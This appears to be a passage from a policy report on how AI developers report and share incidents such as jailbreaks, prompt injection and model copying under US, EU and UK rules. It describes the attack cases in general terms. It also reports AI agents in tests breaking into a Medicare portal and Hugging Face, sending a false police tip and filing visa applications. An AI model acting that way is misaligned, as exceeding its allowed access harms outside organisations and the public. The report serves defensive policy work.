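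| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of similar models | Similar incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
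| CISA's pending rule | Most larger companies in 16 critical sectors | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours for incidents; 24 hours for payments |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, an early state AI law, in September 2025, and President Trump issued an order discouraging such laws that December (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments settle on stricter policies. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework.

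Under SB 53, a developer in California would not have to report case B if no harm followed. The law covers injuries or deaths resulting from stolen weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The only incident that must be reported even if no harm occurs is one in which a model deceives its developer and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A jailbreak would not qualify on that basis, because the user deceives the model.

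SB 53's reporting threshold is high enough to exclude a serious break-in. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, had proposed a broader one, which Governor Newsom vetoed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener called the gap a mistake.

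New York came closer to requiring developers to report jailbreaks. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required them to report a critical failure of their technical controls, or unauthorised use of a model, if the event clearly increased the risk of severe harm. A jailbreak for biological weapons could have met that test before anyone used it. But the state later amended the Act to follow California's definition more closely, so developers in New York probably don't have to report a jailbreak that has caused no harm either.

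In the EU, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Case A could qualify if the leak violated the victim's right to data protection. Case B would not qualify until somebody used the answer to cause harm. Companies that sign the code also promise to revise their risk documents when they learn something that seriously undermines the case for a model's safety. The AI Office might therefore learn of a very effective jailbreak from a revised document, even if no incident report was due.

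CISA's rule would implement a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. The rule was under White House review on 1 October and was likely to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review (2026). A company would have to report an incident only if it actually endangered an information system or the information on it and had substantial effects. Case A might meet this test if it happened to thousands of customers at once. Cases B and C would probably fail it, for the same reasons they fit CISA's playbook badly.

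None of the three AI laws requires the recipient of a report to warn other developers. California's emergency office can pass reports to other parts of government, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary without company names. A developer relying on that summary might learn about an attack a year late. GovAI points out that the EU also does not require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but they had no duty to tell Anthropic or Google what had gone wrong.

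Of these rules, CISA's would carry the clearest duty to warn other companies, but it would rarely apply to a jailbreak. Under the 2022 law, CISA must promptly examine reports of continuing threats for indicators that it can anonymise and send to others, together with advice on defence.

### The late disclosures of 2026

Developers have had to decide for themselves when to report most AI incidents, and in 2026 they often took a long time. CNA reported in November that OpenAI and other companies had disclosed several break-ins by their agents only weeks or months later, in some cases after independent researchers had found them. Unlike in the three cases, no outsider was attacking the model, but these incidents are still useful evidence of how developers behave without a reporting deadline.

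The Australian government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament:

- **19 June:** The agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
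- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after reviewing billions of past runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff noticed the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, but anyone else who discovered the vulnerability could have used it throughout those 12 weeks. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

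A legal deadline would have removed only some of the delay. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to write two weeks sooner than it did, and a 72-hour limit almost four weeks sooner. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because most reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident. Most of the delay also came before detection in the case of Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police. A model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

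The Australian government added to the delay. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox for security tips, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this way of notifying the government "unacceptable", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon said OpenAI's staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. A reporting law would help by giving companies a specific office to contact, provided that its staff read the messages promptly.

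OpenAI has since become faster at reporting hacks. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. So a company can report quickly without a legal duty, but OpenAI did so only after a national scandal.

### Would compulsory reports be less candid?

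The main argument against mandatory reporting is that companies would write their reports to limit legal risk rather than to inform engineers. Hoefer notes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were inadequate. Those details would be very useful to another developer, but also to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company that had to report might therefore give the date, the product and little else. Because deadlines usually start at discovery, it might also have less reason to look for old incidents.

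Australia's experience gives this argument some support. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not written to Services Australia. The government then set up a task force that is considering, among other things, whether OpenAI broke the law. Another developer might well disclose less. OpenAI has nevertheless continued to disclose incidents involving its agents, notifying more than 100 organisations worldwide.

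The Frontier Model Forum also argues that if the law required companies to report every anomaly, regulators would receive so many reports that they could miss the serious ones. It adds that members would probably share fewer jailbreaks with the Forum if doing so could trigger a duty to report them to a regulator. The Forum would prefer narrow duties for serious incidents and voluntary sharing for everything else. Its members would have to comply with any broader duties, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the point about overloading regulators is sensible.

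There is little direct evidence on whether requiring AI developers to report would make them less candid, because the first laws are so new. Not all of the companies seem to fear such a requirement. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations". OpenAI has also asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

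Legislators can also design the duty to report so that companies have less reason to hold back. They could require a short notice of basic facts within days and let the company send its analysis later. CISA's rule and the EU code both provide for further reports as more information emerges. GovAI proposes that governments try safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. It also wants developers to preserve specified data and independent experts to investigate the most serious incidents, so that authorities don't have to rely entirely on a company's own account. ExecutiveGov reports that House Republicans introduced a bill in November to set up an investigations board at CISA, and that nobody would face liability on the basis of the board's findings.

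Notices to victims and details of jailbreaks seem to need different treatment. A victim such as Services Australia needs a quick notice even if it is incomplete, and the case for making that compulsory is strong. Developers need the details of a jailbreak to test their own models, and a legal minimum is unlikely to produce those details. For case B, a regulator could require a brief notice of any jailbreak above a certain severity and leave the sharing of prompts and tests to the Forum or a similar group. The Forum's proposed scale might help regulators choose the threshold.

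### Towards a national reporting standard

The White House began to address incident reporting by AI developers in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website during testing. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, although no law backed the statement. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, later said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

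According to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*, the task force planned ways for developers to report security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks at its first meeting, but did not discuss new laws or regulations. Including jailbreaks matters because existing laws mostly leave them out. The plan is also broader than the voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the same week, which leave out attacks by outsiders.

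The task force met again on 12 November. CNA, citing an administration spokesperson, reports that the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cyber security information. Members also discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The account does not include a deadline, a definition of a safety incident or a decision on whether the standards would be compulsory.

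Congress could also require developers to report incidents to it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that such a requirement might win enough support from both parties to survive a presidential veto, though he is unsure. The law would still have to state whether a developer must report a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has used yet, and whether anyone must then tell the developer's competitors.

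## Which body should run the exchange in the United States?

AI developers can already share warnings with several American bodies, and the Trump administration has been creating more. It has proposed an ISAC for AI, opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for software flaws that AI models find, and set up the White House task force now working on reporting standards. CISA and the older ISACs still run exchanges for ordinary cyber attacks. The table compares these bodies as they stood in early December 2026.

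| Body | Members | Powers | Funding | Speed | Attacks on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Undecided | Probably none over members | Not announced | Not yet open | Unclear |
| Existing ISACs | Organisations in one sector | None over members | Mostly members' fees, with some public money | Already exchange warnings | Some discussion, mainly of attackers who use AI |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, open-source groups, infrastructure operators | Cannot order companies to fix flaws | Existing agency resources | Open since July; one critic fears delays of weeks or months | Built for software flaws |
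| White House task force | Senior officials and outside advisers | Advises the president | Not disclosed | First report due in early 2027 | Its reported charter covers attempts to bypass safeguards |
| CISA and the JCDC | Agencies, companies, foreign partners | Can give orders to federal civilian agencies, but not to companies | Congress, with cuts proposed | No time limits for passing on reports | Breaches of AI systems, but probably not misuse |

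### The planned AI-ISAC

The administration proposed the AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, would lead the work with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House. The centre would spread "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive points out that every other ISAC serves a sector, such as water or finance, so this would be the first for a technology.

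The stated purpose could refer to attacks on AI models, attacks that use AI, or both. Cybersecurity Dive expects the centre to help the government warn businesses about sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in models. Only the warnings about vulnerabilities would do much to help a developer protect its own model.

Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and later its acting director, described the planning for the centre at an industry conference on 3 February 2026. Agencies were circulating a draft memo with a couple of options, and he knew of no launch date. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he wanted the right balance between government and industry leadership and did not want to copy groups that companies already had. He also hoped to get the centre right so that the industry would not feel the need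 to set up "a separate, parallel group" later. But the Frontier Model Forum's members had signed their own sharing agreement eleven months before he spoke.

As far as public reporting shows, the AI-ISAC had not opened by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan. By contrast, the administration launched Gold Eagle six weeks after the president ordered it. The Action Plan set no deadline for the AI-ISAC, which may partly explain the difference.

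### A new centre or the existing ones?

The IT-ISAC, which serves information technology companies, opposes a new centre. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is just one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created separate ISACs for phishing or malware. In the IT-ISAC's view, an ISAC should look at all the threats its members face and help them decide which matter most. The IT-ISAC already discusses AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups, and it exchanges information with other sectors through a national council of ISACs. The government can send any intelligence it has about AI threats through these channels today.

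The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new centre could compete with it for members and attention. Its argument is still persuasive for attacks that use AI. A bank needs much the same warning about a phishing email whether a language model or a person wrote it, and the finance ISAC already knows which banks to tell. The argument is weaker for attacks on models. A jailbreak warning has to reach the few people at each developer who train the model and run its filters, and they may have little to do with a forum for network security staff.

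Banerjee and Aarne argue for a dedicated centre in their paper on AI integrity. They want its members to include the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the largest cloud companies, and the NSA, FBI, CISA and Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The agencies would provide profiles of attackers, unpublished software flaws and alerts about current operations. The companies would provide incident reports, new attack methods and early signs of a coordinated campaign.

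They read the Action Plan's centre as serving sectors that use AI, which would leave out the companies that build it. They also want the centre to cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, and propose that the Department of Homeland Security create an antitrust safe harbour for sharing information about them. They point out that the Frontier Model Forum's agreement lacks government participation and adequate legal protection.

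Their membership list would suit case B, the jailbreak that breaches no computer, because most of the companies able to fix the problem would be members. It would suit case A less well, because when a hidden instruction makes an agent leak data, the victim may be a hospital or a law firm, which would not belong to the centre. An existing ISAC could collect those victims' reports and pass them on, so the two proposals are more compatible than the IT-ISAC's argument implies.

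An exchange also needs money to pay analysts. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, shows how much an ISAC can depend on federal decisions. After changes in federal support for it, these governments are taking on more responsibility for their own defence, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The pilot will give participants OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems. That may help governments with small security teams, but it is different from OpenAI warning them, or other developers, about attacks on its models.

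In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre. In American government, a fusion centre is usually an office where several agencies combine their intelligence. Such an office might handle secret information about attackers better than an industry association would, but developers would still need a way to warn one another.

### How Gold Eagle handles a software flaw

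Gold Eagle deals with a problem that AI models have made much worse, because they can now find software flaws faster than people can check and fix them. Luta Security, a firm that advises on disclosing flaws, cites Anthropic's dashboard, which showed that only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid reported bugs had been patched.

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, twelve days after the deadline.

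The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department jointly manage Gold Eagle, the White House initiative for coordinating work on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. According to *White House Unveils Gold Eagle Cybersecurity Initiative* (Edwards, 2026), the initiative uses existing federal powers and resources, so it did not begin with a budget from Congress. Companies take part voluntarily.

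Officials would not name the companies involved in the clearinghouse (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said they included developers of open-source AI models (Reuters, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). At least one existing ISAC, WaterISAC, also belongs, and it has told water companies that it will pass on anything they can use (*White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*).

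Suppose several companies use AI models to scan a free software library and all find the same flaw. The public descriptions suggest that their reports would go through these steps:

1. Gold Eagle takes in the reports and uses software to check whether they describe a real flaw.
2. It compares them with one another and combines the duplicates.
3. If the flaw meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE, an online system where the people who found a flaw can work privately with those who must fix it.
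4. Analysts at the CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University, may then take up the case with the library's maintainers, who write a patch.
5. CISA, the maintainers and the finders publish the details at the same time, so that users learn of the flaw and the remedy together.

The first three steps follow CISA's account in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, and the last reflects the goal stated in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Gold Eagle supplements the older system, and CISA tells people with ordinary reports to keep using VINCE, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. A company under attack should also keep using the normal incident-reporting channels.

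Critics doubt that Gold Eagle can work quickly. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, warns that the Carnegie Mellon centre has too few analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months. Attackers are much faster; the security company Mandiant said in March that exploits appeared an average of seven days before patches. Moussouris also worries that a single store of unpatched flaws would be a tempting target for hackers, and that researchers do not trust the Treasury as much as they trust CISA and Carnegie Mellon.

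Alex Stamos, the security chief of a company that sells AI coding security, thinks the private sector is already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, sees some value in the project. He thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and how to respond. The government also knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, which could help maintainers decide what to patch first.

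### Would a jailbreak fit?

CISA's legal authority may be broad enough to cover a jailbreak. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains that a security vulnerability can be any "attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. If role-play reliably defeats a model's safety training, that weakness is arguably an attribute of the software. But this argument works only if safety training counts as a security control. And the authority concerns vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure, which might exclude a chatbot for the general public.

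Case B is harder to check than an ordinary software flaw, which an analyst can test by running the program and seeing whether it fails. For case B, the analyst needs access to the model and may have to try the prompt many times. If the request was about weapons, an expert must also judge whether the answer is accurate enough to be dangerous. A government tester such as CAISI is better prepared for this than a centre that coordinates software fixes.

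Deduplication would also be harder. Two reports of one software flaw can usually be traced to the same code, but two people can use the same jailbreak method with prompts that have no sentences in common. Gold Eagle's software could group prompts by meaning, though it might then combine attacks that need different defences.

The final steps assume that somebody can write a patch and users can install it. A jailbreak may have no patch, so publishing its details at an agreed time would be much riskier than publishing those of an ordinary flaw that most users can fix.

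Gold Eagle could handle case A more easily, at least when the problem is in a particular product, as with EchoLeak. In case C, where a network of accounts copies a model, there may be no flaw to fix.

One part of the design, private notice before publication, would still be useful for jailbreaks. When several products contain the same flawed library, a coordinator can tell all the affected companies before anyone publishes the flaw. A jailbreak that works on five developers' models calls for the same kind of coordination, even if each developer then needs a different defence.

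### The White House task force

President Trump announced the leaders of his Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is in charge. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Defense Department technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that the group will coordinate the government's contacts with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

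The Super Intelligence Force's reported charter deals with jailbreaks more directly than the plans for the AI-ISAC or Gold Eagle do. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the group will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. It has 120 days to report to the president, so its recommendations should arrive in early 2027. House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer have questioned whether it will produce lasting protections. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue, and points to how financial regulators manage risk.

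The task force could decide who should run an exchange, but it is poorly suited to running one itself. Its members are mostly senior officials with other jobs, and a developer dealing with an urgent jailbreak needs an office that answers messages on weekends. Clayton can draw on secret intelligence about attackers, which is an advantage, but the choice of leaders may make companies cautious. The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, and a company might say less about a failure if the commission's chairman could read the report.

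CISA is missing from the public plans, as Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* the day after the announcement. Four weeks later, experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). The task force will coordinate with several departments, including the Department of Homeland Security, so CISA may still contribute through its parent department.

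The pattern began before the task force. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had played a secondary role in the response to Anthropic's Mythos and similar models. An unnamed industry source said that cuts and uncertainty had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. This is only one source, but companies that don't know whom to contact may well not share their intelligence at all.

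### CISA's capacity

Roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of CISA's staff, left in the first months of Trump's second term. They included many key experts in fields such as AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The administration's 2026 budget proposed reducing the agency from 3,732 positions to 2,649, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration's latest proposal would cut another $700 million. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office.

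Some of the criticism comes from Trump's own party. Don Bacon, a Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on military cyber policy, said the administration had weakened CISA and should have expanded it (MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*). After the June executive order, Andersen insisted that the agency was ready to play a leading role in carrying it out. In May he had said CISA was working more closely with industry through the JCDC and planning a new working group with infrastructure operators (MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*).

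CISA is hiring again. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* cites a White House statement that the agency has added more than 200 people to essential roles and expects more than 400 more in the coming months. If they all arrive, CISA will have replaced about 600 of the more than 1,000 who left. New staff also have to wait for security clearances, and about 250 prospective employees were waiting in September. The figures do not show how many recruits know anything about language models, which matters more for running the exchange than the total number hired.

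### Critical infrastructure and the House bills

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants the federal government to add AI to the 16 critical infrastructure sectors it recognises, with CISA as the lead agency for cyber threats. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new sector would include model weights, data centres, chips and the systems that developers use to test and align their models. Companies in a designated sector can receive real-time threat intelligence, help with incidents and some free security services.

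Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, argues that CISA makes the most sense because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicts that agencies will fight over any lead role. He also thinks the government could cover the most advanced models through an existing sector, such as information technology.

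Designating AI developers as critical infrastructure would make it easier to justify spending CISA's time on them, and might answer the objection that the agency's authority over vulnerabilities is limited to such infrastructure. But it would not change the definition of a cyber incident, so the agency could protect a developer's data centre from hackers and still have no procedure for handling a jailbreak by a paying customer.

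Several bills in the House would also give CISA more to do. Two Democrats, Troy Carter and Bennie Thompson, reintroduced the CISA Securing AI Task Force Act on 8 October. According to MeriTalk, it would give the agency a year to create an internal task force that would coordinate work on AI security, identify missing skills and brief Congress twice a year. The bill would make someone at CISA responsible for AI security, but MeriTalk mentions no system for receiving or sending warnings.

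In November, House Republicans introduced four more bills, which ExecutiveGov summarises:

- The ROOT CAUSE Act would create the investigations board at CISA. The board could explain a major attack in detail, but only after the damage and a majority vote to investigate.
- The AI INSIGHT Act would help federal civilian agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit what each can access and shut it off. Agencies that watched their agents this closely might notice case A early.
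- The SECURE IT Act would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's role as lead agency for the information technology sector, which it would carry out through CISA.
- The BRIDGE AI Act would set up a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from laboratories, universities and companies.

The SECURE IT and BRIDGE AI bills might help an exchange most. If AI developers count as information technology companies, the SECURE IT bill would give CISA a stronger basis for working with them without a new designation. The BRIDGE AI bill could supply people who understand the developers' reports. All five bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, though members can reintroduce them.

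### How Britain divides the work

Britain has fewer bodies, and the roles of the National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI are easier to tell apart. For a developer with case B, the obvious contact is UK AISI, whose staff can reproduce the attack without anyone first having to decide whether it counts as a cyber incident.

This division does not settle every case. UK AISI also studies agent hijacking, so case A could go to either body, and neither is an obvious choice for case C. There is also no public sign that UK AISI regularly warns a tested company's competitors, and it still depends on developers for early access to their models.

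The United States already has CISA and CAISI, which are rough equivalents of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI. The National Cyber Security Centre has the advantage of belonging to a signals intelligence agency, whereas CISA has to get much of its secret information from the NSA. UK AISI is also much better funded than CAISI. Giving the two American agencies more money and clearer instructions would probably produce a working exchange sooner than creating another organisation, which would have to hire the same scarce experts and win the same companies' trust.

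CISA would take reports like case A, because its experience with victims and networks is most useful there. CAISI would check jailbreaks and, with the reporting company's permission, send the method to other developers, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum for its members and directly for the rest. Case C would need both the developers' account data and the intelligence agencies' knowledge of who is paying, so an AI-ISAC with the membership Banerjee and Aarne describe might suit it best. The agencies could share one reporting address and sort the messages themselves, but they would need staff on duty at all hours to avoid a delay like the one after OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

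## Does the law protect a company that shares a jailbreak?

Whichever body runs the exchange, a developer's lawyers will want to know the legal risks of sending a report. A user might sue the developer for sharing a private conversation, or a regulator might treat the report as an admission of wrongdoing. If several developers ban the same customers, those customers might accuse them of acting as a cartel.

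The main American law addressing these worries is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). Lawyers often call it "CISA 2015", which is easily confused with CISA, the agency. The Act probably protects a developer that reports case A, the hidden instruction that makes an agent leak data, but it may well not protect one that shares case B, the jailbreak that breaches no computer. In early December 2026, the Act was days from expiring.

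### What the 2015 Act offers

Before 2015, companies had some good reasons to keep quiet about attacks. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the fear of exposing business secrets to competitors, attracting antitrust investigations and provoking shareholder lawsuits. It gives the example of the ILOVEYOU computer worm in May 2000, which a finance industry group knew about hours before the government did but did not directly report to the relevant agencies. The article does not show that fear of lawsuits stopped the group from reporting it, though a bank's lawyers would understandably have advised caution.

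Congress kept sharing voluntary and offered companies several protections if they followed certain rules.

| Subject | What the Act does | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Blocks suits over the sharing or receipt of threat information | Reports to the government must normally go through Department of Homeland Security channels |
| Antitrust | Lets competitors exchange threat information and help each other respond | Does not permit boycotts, dividing up a market or exchanging customer lists |
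| Public records | Exempts reports to the government from federal and state disclosure laws | Covers only information that qualifies under the Act |
| Legal privilege | Lets a company report to the federal government without giving up privilege or trade secret protection | Creates no privilege that the company did not already have |
| Regulators | Stops agencies from using a report to take action against a company's lawful activities | Agencies may still use reports to inform rules on cyber security |

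The best agency to test a jailbreak is probably CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. But a developer that emailed a jailbreak to CAISI could not count on the same protection from lawsuits as it would have through a designated Homeland Security channel. Developers that share directly with each other don't have to go through the government to get this protection.

The protection also covers only the sharing itself. If case A happened to a hospital's agent and the developer reported it to CISA, a patient whose records leaked could not sue the developer for making the report, but could still sue over the leak.

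The recipient also gets some protection. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the Act creates no duty to share information or act on it. A developer that receives fifty jailbreaks can therefore test the worst five first without taking on a new legal duty to address the rest.

To qualify, a company has to share for a cybersecurity purpose, which broadly means protecting a computer system or the information on it. It must keep the information secure and remove personal details unrelated to the threat. A company that receives a report must also obey any lawful restrictions the sender attached to it, which may give a Traffic Light Protocol marking some legal force. Finally, the information has to be a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure", and this condition is the hardest one for a jailbreak to meet.

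### The definitions

The Act defines "cyber threat indicator" much more broadly than security teams use the word "indicator". The definition covers information needed to describe or identify any of several things, including a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident caused. A description of a technique can therefore qualify, as can a full account of an attack, like the record for case A earlier in this report.

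Several parts of this definition depend on what counts as a cybersecurity threat. The U.S. Code (2024) defines one as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. An action does not count if the First Amendment protects it, or if it "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" or a consumer licensing agreement.

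PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, paraphrases the definition of a security control as a safeguard that protects a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security vulnerability is a weakness that could help someone defeat such a control. So even if a company calls a jailbreak a vulnerability instead of a threat, the definition still depends on the same three aims of computer security.

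A defensive measure is an action, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability. A filter that catches hidden instructions would be one. Congress excluded measures that destroy or substantially harm other people's systems without their consent.

The following interpretations of how these words apply to the three cases are not settled law, and a court could disagree with any of them.

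### Case A probably qualifies

Case A fits the definition of a threat fairly easily, because the attack is an unauthorised effort to harm the confidentiality of information.

One part of the definition of an indicator seems to fit this kind of attack closely. As reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1501. Definitions*, it covers methods of causing a user with legitimate access to "unwittingly enable the defeat of a security control". Here the user asks an agent to read a web page and unknowingly gives the attacker access. A lawyer might object that the attack defeated no control, because the agent already had permission to read the mailbox and open web addresses. But the developer could rely instead on the part of the definition that covers the harm from an incident, including a description of the stolen information.

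### Case B is doubtful

The developer's best argument for case B is that a model's trained refusals are a technical safeguard and the jailbreak defeats them. The difficulty is that a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent protects people who might be poisoned, but does little for the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the computers that run the model. Those computers work normally during the jailbreak.

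The developer could argue, as it might under CISA's playbook, that integrity includes a system behaving as its owner intended. It could also note that the definition of a threat mentions "security" as well as confidentiality, integrity and availability, which may allow for other kinds of protection. But if integrity covered every departure from the owner's wishes, it would cover a customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to write a poem, which Congress probably did not intend.

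The exclusion for consumer terms of service is another obstacle. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary personal account has broken the developer's usage policy and perhaps nothing else. A business customer who sends the same prompt under a commercial contract may fall outside the exclusion, because the contract is not a consumer one. The wording therefore allows protection to depend on which kind of account the attacker bought, which would be an odd result.

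The kind of harm a jailbreak enables may matter even more. A threat must involve harm to an information system, but not necessarily the developer's own. In Anthropic's GTG-1002 case, the attackers jailbroke Claude and used it to break into other organisations' networks. Information about that jailbreak probably qualifies, because the jailbreak was an action through one system that led to unauthorised efforts against others. If a jailbreak instead produces instructions for a biological weapon, information about it may not qualify, because the jailbreak does not threaten any computer.

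This leads to a strange result for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request. Suppose a tester finds one while asking about pathogens. If the developer confirms that the jailbreak also gets the model to write working malware, the developer can describe it as a method of helping people attack computers, which makes the claim to protection much stronger. But the developer's concern about malware would have to be genuine. A court might be skeptical of a company that ran one malware test just to bring a report about pathogens within the Act.

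A company that shares a filter instead of the jailbreak faces the same legal question, because the filter is a defensive measure only if it deals with a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability.

### Case C could go either way

The argument for covering case C, the network of accounts that copies a model, is strongest when the operators use deception. If they give false names, hide their location and spread queries across hundreds of accounts to stay under a limit, they have defeated controls the developer uses to decide who may have access. The developer could also argue that the model's abilities are valuable information stored on its computers, which the operators are trying to extract.

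On the other side, the developer was willing to sell the answers, and the service stays available. The exclusion for terms of service seems to apply if the accounts are consumer accounts and the operators' only violation is breaking the term against training a rival model. The developer would have a stronger case if the operators used stolen payment cards or false identities, because they would then have done more than break its terms.

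Specialists who want to change the law also seem unsure how much it already covers. CNAS wants Congress to say explicitly that companies may share signs of model copying, such as unusual query patterns and coordinated extraction. Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he would "absolutely" like Congress to add definitions for threats such as distillation attacks.

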